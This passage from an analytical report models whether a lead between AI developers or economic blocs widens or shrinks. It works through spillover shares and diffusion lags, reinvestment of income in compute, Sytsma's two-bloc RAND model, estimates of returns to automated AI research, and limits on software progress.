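| 3 months | 12.5% | 4.2 |
| 2 months | 6% | 11 |
| 1 month | 0.8% | About 116 |

The gap closes if discoveries take longer than about 4.5 months to double, and grows if they double faster than that. With a spillover share of one half, no lead could last if knowledge spread instantly, but an elevenfold lead is possible when discoveries double every two months.

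The four-month case is close to the boundary, and two of the assumptions could change the result. If AI does the research on constant compute, growth was slower six months ago than it is now, so the older discoveries are larger than the steady formula implies. This moves the boundary to about 3.9 months, and a small lead would then still shrink, very slowly, at four months. If only the follower learns, the critical share at $p = 1.5$ is 15%, which moves the boundary under the steady formula to 3.4 months.

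The formula uses the doubling time of the flow of discoveries, not of software. With constant compute and AI doing the research, this flow rises as $S^{\,p}$, so at $p = 1.5$ it grows 1.5 times as fast as software. If software doubles every six months, the flow of discoveries doubles every four. Using the six-month doubling time by mistake would give an effective share of 25% and imply convergence, whereas the correct four-month doubling time gives 18% and a growing lead.

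The analysis above assumes an absolute spillover, in which the follower receives units of software. A delay matters much less in the percentage version. If software grows at a constant rate, the leader's monthly percentage gain was the same six months ago as it is today, so the effective share stays at $\sigma$. It falls only if the growth rate is rising.

A single figure for "diffusion" can mislead because the share of knowledge that spreads and the delay before it spreads have different effects. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) separates how late a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there end up using it. Differences in arrival times account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use account for the divergence in the twentieth. In AI, one developer's products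 could trail another's by only a short time even if only a small share of the underlying methods spreads between them.

A delay also separates the developers' blow-up dates. With instant spillovers, both reached blow-up on the same date for any positive share. With a six-month delay, the follower reaches blow-up later, because when the leader gets there, the follower has received only part of what the leader had discovered six months earlier, which is a finite amount. The gap is at most six months, because by then the leader's final burst of discoveries has begun to arrive. In these equations, that limit holds for any positive share, even if the follower started years behind.

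## What if income from AI buys more compute?

The equations so far treat each developer's compute as given. But developers pay for chips with revenue and investors' money, and both depend on how good their products are. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI's compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue per gigawatt was about $10 billion in both years. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the growth in compute was funded by revenue and how much by investors.

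This cycle doesn't necessarily widen a lead. If revenue is proportional to compute and two developers reinvest the same share of it, their chips grow at the same rate and $k$ stays constant. For the cycle to widen the lead, better software has to bring in more income. Suppose it does, and the ratio of compute follows the ratio of software:

$$k = q^{w}$$

With $w = 1$, a developer with twice its rival's software can afford twice the chips. Without spillovers, the leader's growth rate divided by the follower's was $k^{\lambda} q^{p-1}$, which now becomes $q^{\lambda w + p - 1}$. The income cycle therefore adds $\lambda w$ to the feedback exponent. (Here too, results without a named source are new algebra and arithmetic.)

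For example, suppose AI does the research with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$, so that $p = 0.8$. Because returns are below 1, a lead between developers with equal compute would shrink. With $w = 1$, the lead behaves as if $p$ were 1.4, and it grows unless the instant two-way spillover share is above 17%. With $w = 0.5$, it behaves as if $p$ were 1.1, and a share of 5% is enough to stop the lead from growing.

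Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind in their model, and calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it (an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%). Here, $w$ is the elasticity of income with respect to software times the elasticity of compute with respect to income, so the loop is weak if either is small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* makes the related point that the compute gap between frontier developers and those behind them may shrink if revenue stops growing fast enough to justify the spending.

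The income cycle can also speed up growth in the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this cycle with feedback between research sectors. In the paper's simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

### Sytsma's two blocs

The most detailed model of how income affects a lead is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Sytsma uses it to study when one economic bloc's early lead over another in advanced AI becomes a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that economic feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

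The model tracks log gaps between the blocs, as the last section did for software. The technology gap, $x$, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, $z$, is the difference in how much AI labour the two economies use. The hardware gap, $h$, is the difference in the physical capacity to run AI, and $y$ is the income gap. With plain letters in place of Sytsma's Greek ones, and after any initial head start has faded, the equations are

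$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x + b z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = c x - d z, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = m y - n h$$

Time is in years. Deployment improves technology at rate $b$ because developers learn from running AI at scale. Better technology encourages deployment at rate $c$, and income pays for hardware at rate $m$. The deployment gap closes by itself at rate $d$, and the hardware gap at rate $n$.

The technology term, $a$, combines self-improvement and diffusion. It is positive if the leader's better technology speeds up its own progress by more than diffusion helps the follower catch up, and negative if diffusion is stronger. Sytsma gives the example of $a = -0.14$, which halves the technology gap in about five years. The same value could result from slow diffusion with no self-improvement, or from strong self-improvement with slightly stronger diffusion. In the last section's notation, $a$ corresponds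 to $(p-1)g - \delta$, which rises as software progress speeds up, whereas Sytsma keeps $a$ constant.

If businesses can invest quickly, factories and other ordinary capital follow productivity and the income gap is $x + z$. If they can't, capital adjusts gradually, following a separate equation. When the leader wants a larger deployment gap than its hardware gap allows, only the part that the hardware supports raises income and improves technology.

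The model assumes that AI can replace people in any job and that its operators keep it under control. It leaves out alliances and third countries. Sytsma also considers a version in which AI replaces people imperfectly, and finds that the size and speed of the divergence change but that it can still happen.

### How a lead can grow although technology diffuses

When hardware is plentiful, only the first two equations matter. Suppose both gaps grow or shrink at the same rate $u$. Then

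$$u x = a x + b z, \qquad u z = c x - d z$$

The second equation gives $z = cx/(u + d)$, and substituting this into the first gives

$$u^2 - (a - d)\,u - (ad + bc) = 0$$

The two solutions for $u$ add up to $a - d$, called the trace, and their product is $-(ad + bc)$, called the determinant. Any path of the two gaps is a combination of the two solutions, so the lead is certain to disappear only if both are negative. That requires a negative sum and a positive product:

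$$a - d < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -ad - bc > 0$$

If technology diffuses, $a$ is negative and can be written as $-s$, where $s$ is the rate at which the technology gap closes by itself. The determinant condition then fails, and the lead grows, when

$$bc > s d$$

One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "development flywheel", has $s = d = 0.2$ and $b = c = 0.9$. If the leader is 10 log points ahead in both technology and deployment, diffusion removes 2 points a year from each gap, but each gap adds 9 points a year to the other. Both gaps therefore grow at a rate of 70% a year despite diffusion.

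Sytsma associates a failed trace condition with self-reinforcing technology and a failed determinant condition with the flywheel, but the determinant is enough to test for both. If $a$ is above zero, the determinant, $-ad - bc$, is negative, so a lead grows even if the trace condition holds. With $a = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, for example, the trace is negative, but the technology gap still grows by at least 10% a year.

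### When hardware is the bottleneck

If the leader has too little hardware for the deployment it wants, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. With fast investment the income gap is $x + h$, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -s x + b h, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = m x - (n - m)\,h$$

These have the same form as before, and the lead grows when

$$b m > s\,(n - m)$$

The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. Income from the hardware lead also buys more hardware, which slows the closing of the hardware gap from $n$ to $n - m$, so reinvestment appears on both sides of the condition. If both gaps close at 20% a year and $m$ is 0.05, the lead grows only if $b$ is above 0.6. If $m$ is 0.1, $b$ only has to be above 0.2.

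Slow capital investment delays the income gap but doesn't change this threshold for whether the gap grows. Sytsma treats slow investment separately, with several stability conditions, but his formulas reduce to the same inequality.

The table shows the long-run growth rates of the log gaps in Sytsma's four illustrative cases, calculated from his parameters with fast investment.

| Case | Enough hardware | Hardware is the bottleneck |
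|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall ($a = -0.25$) | −18% a year | −22% a year |
| Stable gap ($a = -0.15$) | +13% | −2% |
| Development flywheel ($a = -0.2$) | +70% | +15% |
| Intelligence explosion ($a = 0.1$) | +14% | +20% |

In the stable case, the lead would grow if the leader could get all the hardware it wanted. With a shortage, the lead shrinks, but so slowly that most of it remains after 20 years. In the explosion case, a shortage speeds up the divergence because $m$ is 0.15, and income widens the hardware gap faster than the gap closes by itself.

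### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn uniformly at random from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Range per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology term, $a$ | −0.30 to 0.50 | Depreciation of research at the low end, an assumed AI speed-up at the high end |
| Learning from deployment, $b$ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Technology to deployment, $c$ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
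| Closing of deployment gap, $d$ | 0.09 to 0.36 | Spread of smartphones |
| Income to hardware, $m$ | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| Closing of hardware gap, $n$ | 0.10 to 0.37 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |

Each run begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware by up to one log point (a factor of 2.7) a year each. These advantages then fade. The four head starts, each combined with fast and slow investment, give eight groups of 500 runs.

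In each group, 20% to 24% of runs converged, and 39% to 62% reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. The share reaching that gap was highest with a two-year head start and fast investment. The remaining runs were diverging but hadn't reached a 100-fold gap. Their income gap after 20 years averaged only about 30%, but they already count as cases of decisive economic advantage under Sytsma's definition.

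Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 had a positive technology term. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment and 2 through deployment alone. Deployment alone is so rarely the route because a leader that deploys quickly usually runs short of hardware, and the hardware loop then takes over. The author's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to 100-fold of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

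### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma then reran the 100-fold cases with the follower acting once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's technological progress and limits its hardware, for example by restricting its supply of advanced chips. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

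| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without.

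The contrast depends partly on the assumed size of the policy. Strong denial lowers $a$ by 0.06, but the positive values of $a$ in the simulations average 0.25, so most stay well above zero. A policy that cut $a$ by 0.3 would presumably look much better. The right-hand column also comes from only about 80 runs. It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's access to chips.

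Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. If the follower acts soon enough, strong denial prevents about 25% of the 100-fold gaps in the self-reinforcing cases, instead of 12%. But the stability conditions don't include the size of the lead, so a policy that could reverse the divergence can still do so after a delay. Early action mainly helps by keeping the gap under 100-fold until the simulation ends.

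### How much the results depend on the ranges

The range for $a$ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so $a$ is above zero in about 62% of the draws, and in those a lead always grows. In the other 38%, the condition for hardware shortages predicts convergence a little more than half the time, or in about 20% of all draws. That is almost exactly the share that converged. If the leader never ran short of hardware, only about 5% of draws would converge. The 20% figure therefore follows almost directly from the chosen ranges.

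The online summary cites the 40% to 60% of runs that reached 100-fold as evidence that decisive advantages don't need exceptional assumptions. But in most draws, self-improvement is assumed to outpace diffusion. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive $a$, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached 100-fold, compared with 82 of the roughly 1,500 others (about 5%). If only one draw in ten had a positive $a$, about 13% of all runs would reach 100-fold instead of 51%, and about 61% of the runs that did would have self-reinforcing technology, instead of 96%. Sytsma describes the simulations as a way to explore the model under deep uncertainty, not as forecasts.

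The upper limit of 0.50 is also uncertain. Sytsma starts with software progress of 1.4 log points a year, or a doubling every six months. He assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, based on Forethought's estimates (covered in the next section), which adds 4.2 points a year. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that 25% of the speed-up stays with the leader after diffusion. Multiplying these gives 0.53, which he rounds down. If 10% stayed with the leader, the limit would be 0.21. The 25% is not based on data, and it already assumes part of the answer to how much a leader can keep.

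Another problem with the calculation is that it gives the leader's extra growth in log points a year, but the equation multiplies $a$ by the existing gap. The two amounts are equal only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. Suppose the leader starts 1.65 times ahead, a log gap of 0.5. If it gains a constant 0.5 log points a year, it is 20 times ahead after five years and 245 times after ten. With $a = 0.5$ and no help from deployment, it is about 440 times ahead after five years and $10^{32}$ times after ten. No real technology gap could grow like that, so the fastest runs are of little use for estimating how long dominance would take.

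The lower limit of −0.30 may understate how fast a technology gap closes. At that rate, half of the gap closes in 2.3 years. Gan's copying rate of 10.6% a month is about 1.27 a year, four times as fast. If Gan's rate applied and there was no self-improvement, the hardware loop with mid-range values ($n = 0.235$ and $m = 0.05$) would sustain a lead only if $b$ were above 4.7, and Sytsma's range for $b$ ends at 1. However, Gan's rate is a judgment, and it applies to AI capabilities. Sytsma's technology gap is in the productivity of a whole economy, where improvements probably spread more slowly.

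Another limit Sytsma notes is that his model assumes each gap closes at a constant rate, however large it becomes. He writes in a footnote that if catch-up got stronger as the gap grew, leads would diverge in fewer cases, and gaps that would have grown without limit would become very large but finite.

Suppose $a$ is 0.1 for small gaps and falls by 0.02 for each unit increase in the log of the lead. A lead that starts at a factor of 1.65 then grows to 9.5 after 20 years and eventually levels off at about 150. With a constant $a$, it would reach 40 after 20 years. Catch-up could also weaken as the gap grows, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's estimates for countries, and a constant rate would then understate how fast the lead grows.

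## How strong are the returns to AI research?

Whether a lead between equal developers widens depends first on the feedback exponent $p$, which for automated research means whether $r$ is above 1. Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so the estimates start from research by people and adjust for what automation would change. As before, calculations without a named source are new to this report.

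### What past progress implies

If software and research input both grow steadily, $r$ is software's growth rate divided by the input's. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought uses a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in the programming workforce, which gives an $r$ of 4. It warns readers to be especially cautious about this figure.

The best data are for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated $r$ at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same approach gives estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

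These figures leave out improvements that make AI more capable without making it cheaper, and techniques that developers add after the main training phase. Forethought allows for both and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then cuts this to between 0.5 and 2, because its scenario holds the stock of chips fixed. In the past, a growing stock of chips let researchers run more experiments each year and find new easy improvements at each new scale of hardware.

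Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes the same kind of adjustment one step at a time.

| Step | Estimate of $r$ after the step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Better training efficiency also buys more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques added after the main training phase | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
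| Software is closer to its limits by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

The upward and downward adjustments almost cancel, so the estimate ends up near where it started. The report's range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that $r$ is above 1.

Changing one judgement in the table is enough to move the result to the threshold. The step from 1.4 to 2.8 assumes that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings instead of two, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The last row would be about 1.0 with 1.7 and 1.5 with 2.5. The report's estimate from efficiency gains alone is 1 to 2.

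### When experiments need compute

The image recognition estimate credits all progress to researchers, although their compute was growing too. That matters because AI can replace researchers but not chips. Suppose research input is $L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$, where $L$ is AI labour, $C$ is compute for experiments and $\alpha$ (alpha) is the weight of labour. Better software increases $L$ but leaves $C$ alone, so

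$$p = 1 + \alpha\lambda - \beta$$

When $\alpha = 1$, $p$ is the full-feedback value from the first section, and when $\alpha = 0$, it is $1 - \beta$, the value when people do the research. Forethought's central values are $\lambda = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which give $p = 1.05$. Each doubling of software therefore raises the growth rate by only 3.5%. Forethought's estimates of $r$ include only labour, so $r$ here is $\alpha\lambda/\beta$, or 1.2.

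Using a fixed $\alpha$ means assuming that more AI labour can always make up for part of a shortage of compute. How far it can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. At exactly 1, the formula above holds. Above 1, labour can replace compute more and more easily. Below 1, a lack of experiments eventually limits research, and further AI labour adds almost nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives the condition for explosive growth in each case. The conditions are shown below in the notation used here, with Forethought's central values.

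| Elasticity of substitution | $p$ once AI labour is abundant | Value | Critical spillover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $1 + \lambda - \beta$ | 1.35 | 15% |
| Exactly 1 | $1 + \alpha\lambda - \beta$ | 1.05 | 2% |
| Below 1 | $1 - \beta$ | 0.75 | None: leads shrink anyway |

The paper then tries to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, using 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and research compute per employee rose more than proportionally. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute looks like a good substitute for staff.

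An alternative version measures experiments instead of chips, and assumes that a useful experiment needs more compute as the firm's largest models grow. Models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to staff. The firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that staff and experiments are only useful in fixed proportions.

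The two answers differ because they assume different things about whether better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. They do if the lab can learn from experiments of a fixed size. But if experiments must stay close to the size of the largest model, the number a lab can run doesn't change, because better algorithms allow both larger models and larger experiments.

Forethought expects labs to learn a lot from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But in the four-firm model, a one-time gain in the ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't remove the limit. AI would have to keep getting better at it, so that each generation could learn as much as the last from smaller experiments.

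The panel data can't show which version is right. A news report put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and the paper applies that ratio to every firm and every year. The number of frontier-scale experiments is therefore constant in the data, as the paper points out, so the version built on experiments has to be estimated without any variation in how many a firm runs. The true ratio may also be very different, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments.

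The chip version has problems too. If it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but doing so reverses it. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

The value of $\lambda$ is also in doubt. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If researchers run out of tasks they can usefully do in parallel, both $\lambda$ and $r$ fall as AI labour grows. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a drop in $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers $r$ from 1.2 to 0.8. The article still predicts that automation will produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

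The time it takes to train each new model could also slow progress. Forethought assumes that each time the pace of progress doubles, training must take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. This raises the number of software doublings needed to double the pace from about five to six, and lowers the critical share only from 9% to 8%.

Burtsev finds a firmer limit when the delay itself doesn't shrink. A small gain in capability can multiply by at most a fixed factor per development cycle, however much research a developer does. That factor is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. The same limit applies to a small lead, so if the factor is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, a 2% lead can grow to at most about 3% in three months.

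### What the estimates mean for a lead

The critical spillover share was $(p-1)/(p+1)$ for two developers with equal compute who each gain a share of the other's discoveries. Calculating it from $r$ also requires the exponent on AI labour. The table uses both 0.3, which is Forethought's central value ($\lambda = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$), and 0.6, which applies if compute for experiments is not a constraint.

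| Source of the estimate | $r$ | Critical share, exponent 0.3 | Critical share, exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | None | None |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1% | 3% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 4% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 5% | 10% |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 10% | 18% |
| Forethought, general best guess on fixed chips | 0.5 to 2 | None to 7% | None to 13% |
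| Forethought, step-by-step median | 1.2 | 2% | 5% |
| Forethought, step-by-step range | 0.4 to 3.6 | None to 10% | None to 18% |

At the step-by-step median with an exponent of 0.3, a lead stops growing if each developer gains 2.5% of the other's discoveries. Even at the top of the range, a lead can grow only if that share is below 10%, or below 18% with the larger exponent. These thresholds apply only to the absolute version of a spillover, since the percentage version has no critical share.

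### How strong is the feedback today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution is already large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They trace a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. In effect, progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of three numbers along this loop is above 1.

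The return to research is the same ratio of growth rates as before, but with all research inputs in the denominator, not just staff. Algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. To estimate how algorithms affect capability, the paper uses Epoch AI's capability index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold (one e-fold), and assumes that the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The third number is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. The product of these three numbers reaches 1 when that increase is about $1/6.5$, which gives the earlier threshold of 15% a point.

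There is little data on that last number. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points since early 2025. These give the earlier figure of 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true product may be lower.

If the product is 0.6 and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.6 (a return to research of 1), $p$ is about 0.76. A lead between two developers with equal compute would then shrink even if neither learned anything from the other. If the product rose to 1.3 and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stayed the same, $p$ would be 1.18 and the critical share would be 8%.

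The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The paper cites one estimate of a tenfold gain a year for the whole process of building a model, not only the main training phase. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the required gain per point to 7%, below the reported 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI for coding already makes up much of research spending, the return to research is lower than 1.

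Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula for the gain per point that doesn't rely on surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by the value of a more capable AI relative to more copies of the old one. They put the second factor at 0.15 to 0.3, from estimates made in 2023. For the gain to reach 15%, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending at the upper value, and even all of it would fall just short at the lower value. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a quarter to a half of spending would be enough. The formula leaves out software that makes each copy cheaper to run, so it probably understates the feedback.

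The paper predicts that the loop will keep getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project, and the models made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But AI could get much better at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making training code faster, while improving slowly at other work in the economy. A developer's lead in software would then be larger than its lead in things that matter to customers or governments.

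### Feedback through chips and other industries

AI could speed up chip design and chip production as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that feedback through software is enough on its own to keep progress accelerating, 65% for feedback through better chip designs, and 80% for feedback through making more chips. Returns have been higher in hardware than in software. Each doubling of cumulative research has halved the cost of computing power about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought suspects these figures are somewhat too high.

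The model by Davidson and colleagues combines the income cycle with feedback between research sectors. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no sector could produce explosive growth on its own.

For example, suppose software progress is proportional to software level raised to the power 0.9 times chip quality raised to the power 0.2, and chip progress follows the same rule with the exponents swapped. If one field stood still, the other's growth rate would fall, because 0.9 is below 1. If both improve together, each field's progress rises with their common level raised to the power 1.1, so their growth rates rise. With many fields, 1.1 is replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents, which shows how strongly each field's progress depends on the level of every field. Davidson and colleagues find that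 bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

Feedback from better AI to better chips doesn't necessarily widen a lead between AI developers. If the chip maker sells the improved chips to both developers, both speed up and their compute ratio stays the same. Only feedback that a developer keeps for itself enters the exponent that determines how the gap changes. If the developers were two countries with separate chip industries, each would keep much more of the feedback for itself.

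### The jump when AI takes over

The switch to AI researchers would widen a lead in one step, long before $r$ has much effect. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. It estimates that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

In Forethought's research equation, thirty times as many researchers working in parallel speed progress up by a factor of $30^{0.3} = 2.8$, and thirty times the thinking speed by a factor of $30^{0.5} = 5.5$, for a combined factor of 15. Surveys of researchers gave 10 and 28, depending on how the question was worded. Forethought chose a lower median because less advanced AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

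Suppose software doubles every three months before the switch and every 11 days after it, an eightfold speed-up. Two developers with equal compute make the switch one month apart and learn nothing from each other. Before either switches, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.26. By the time the follower switches, the leader is ahead by a factor of 6.3. The lead grows this much even if $r$ is below 1, though in that case it shrinks after the follower switches.

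Whether a follower copying at a fixed rate can keep up also depends on the speed-up. With software doubling every 11 days and $p = 1.05$, a small lead grows by about 9% a month through the leader's own research, so a follower that closes 10% of the gap each month would keep it roughly constant. That growth would be 37% a month at the top of the range, with a 32-fold speed-up, and only 2% at the bottom.

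### What a ceiling does to a lead

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. Forethought guesses that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in training efficiency above the first AI that can do all AI research. It assumes that training such an AI takes about $10^{28}$ computing operations, while a human brain performs an estimated $10^{24}$ over a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of about four orders of magnitude (2 to 6, allowing for uncertainty).

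It adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for going beyond the brain. A brain has about $10^{14}$ connections but takes in only about $10^{9}$ data points in 30 years, far fewer than AI developers would use for a system of that size. Better teaching material and direct exchange of information between AI copies might add more. All these factors are guesses. For comparison, the 700-fold gain in training efficiency since GPT-2 is just under three orders of magnitude.

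Forethought assumes that $r$ falls linearly to zero as software approaches the ceiling. On its central estimates, $r$ starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, so $r$ drops below 1 once training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. By then, a 10% lead between otherwise equal developers who share nothing would have grown to less than 13%, and it would shrink afterwards. The range of possible outcomes is wide, but on these estimates the phase in which a lead grows would hardly matter.

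The table shows a case that favours the leader more. $r$ starts at 2, the exponent on AI labour is 0.3, software initially doubles in one month, and the ceiling is 40 doublings away (about a trillion-fold). The follower has the same compute, learns nothing from the leader and is always one month behind.

| Month | Leader's software doubles in | Ratio lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 days | 2.0 |
| 6 | 14 days | 3.8 |
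| 11 | 9 days | 13 |
| 14 | 20 days | 3.4 |
| 18 | 2 to 3 months | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5 months | 1.1 |

The ratio returns towards 1 as the follower also nears the ceiling, but the leader is more than three times ahead for almost ten months. The size and length of this advantage depend on the clock-time lead. With a lead of three months instead of one, the ratio peaks at about 1,700 and doesn't fall below 3 until month 19. Whether the later convergence helps the follower depends on what the leader can do during that period and whether the follower could undo it.

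A developer with more chips reaches the software ceiling sooner, but the ratio between the two developers' software levels still ends at 1. Only its lead in compute remains, because the same software does more on more chips.

The parts of the work that AI can't improve can also lower the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, overall efficiency only about doubles. Progress speeds up and then stalls, and a follower that goes through the same spurt a few months later catches up again.

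Burtsev shows more generally that near a finite limit, the difficulty of progress grows faster than any bounded feedback can offset, so self-amplification has to end. But this limit applies to one way of building AI, and a new architecture or scientific advance could raise it. If the leader finds that advance while the follower is still approaching the old limit, the ratio may start to grow again before it has returned to 1.

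## How much do rivals learn from each other, and how late?

A lead depends on the returns to research, the spillover share $\sigma$ and the diffusion lag $\tau$. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ or $\tau$ directly for a pair of AI developers. Researchers have measured how much progress is common to the whole field and how many months the followers' models trail the leaders', but we can infer less about $\sigma$ and $\tau$ from these measurements than it seems. As before, calculations without a named source are new.

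### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It tests whether leading developers have techniques that rivals lack or simply train on more compute. A regression splits the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model. The period effect represents progress that all developers share, and the developer effect is the "secret sauce".

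We can restate each effect as a multiple of compute. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. With the same compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) have log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). That difference has the same effect as increasing compute by $0.69/0.79 = 0.88$ orders of magnitude, or a factor of 7.5.

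The gaps between developers are larger. Models from Microsoft and Nvidia score as well as small developers' models trained with about 60 times as much compute. The regression coefficients imply smaller advantages over small developers for the frontier companies: about 6-fold for Google, 9-fold for Anthropic, 10-fold for OpenAI and 13-fold for xAI. The last three estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. The 61-fold gap is therefore a poor guide to how far apart two frontier developers are.

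Compute matters far more at the frontier. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. That alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while model-specific effects lowered the log-odds by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less compute-efficient than other OpenAI models.

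The choice of starting point exaggerates the growth in compute, though. GPT-4, from the same period as Llama 2, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4.5 used about 190 times as much. That increase is still worth 1.8 in log-odds, well above the 0.7 from shared progress. Mertens and his co-authors conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

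None of these numbers measures the spillover share. The 7.5-fold gain would be the same whether one company discovered everything and the others copied it or all of them made the same discoveries separately, but the spillover share would be high in the first case and zero in the second.

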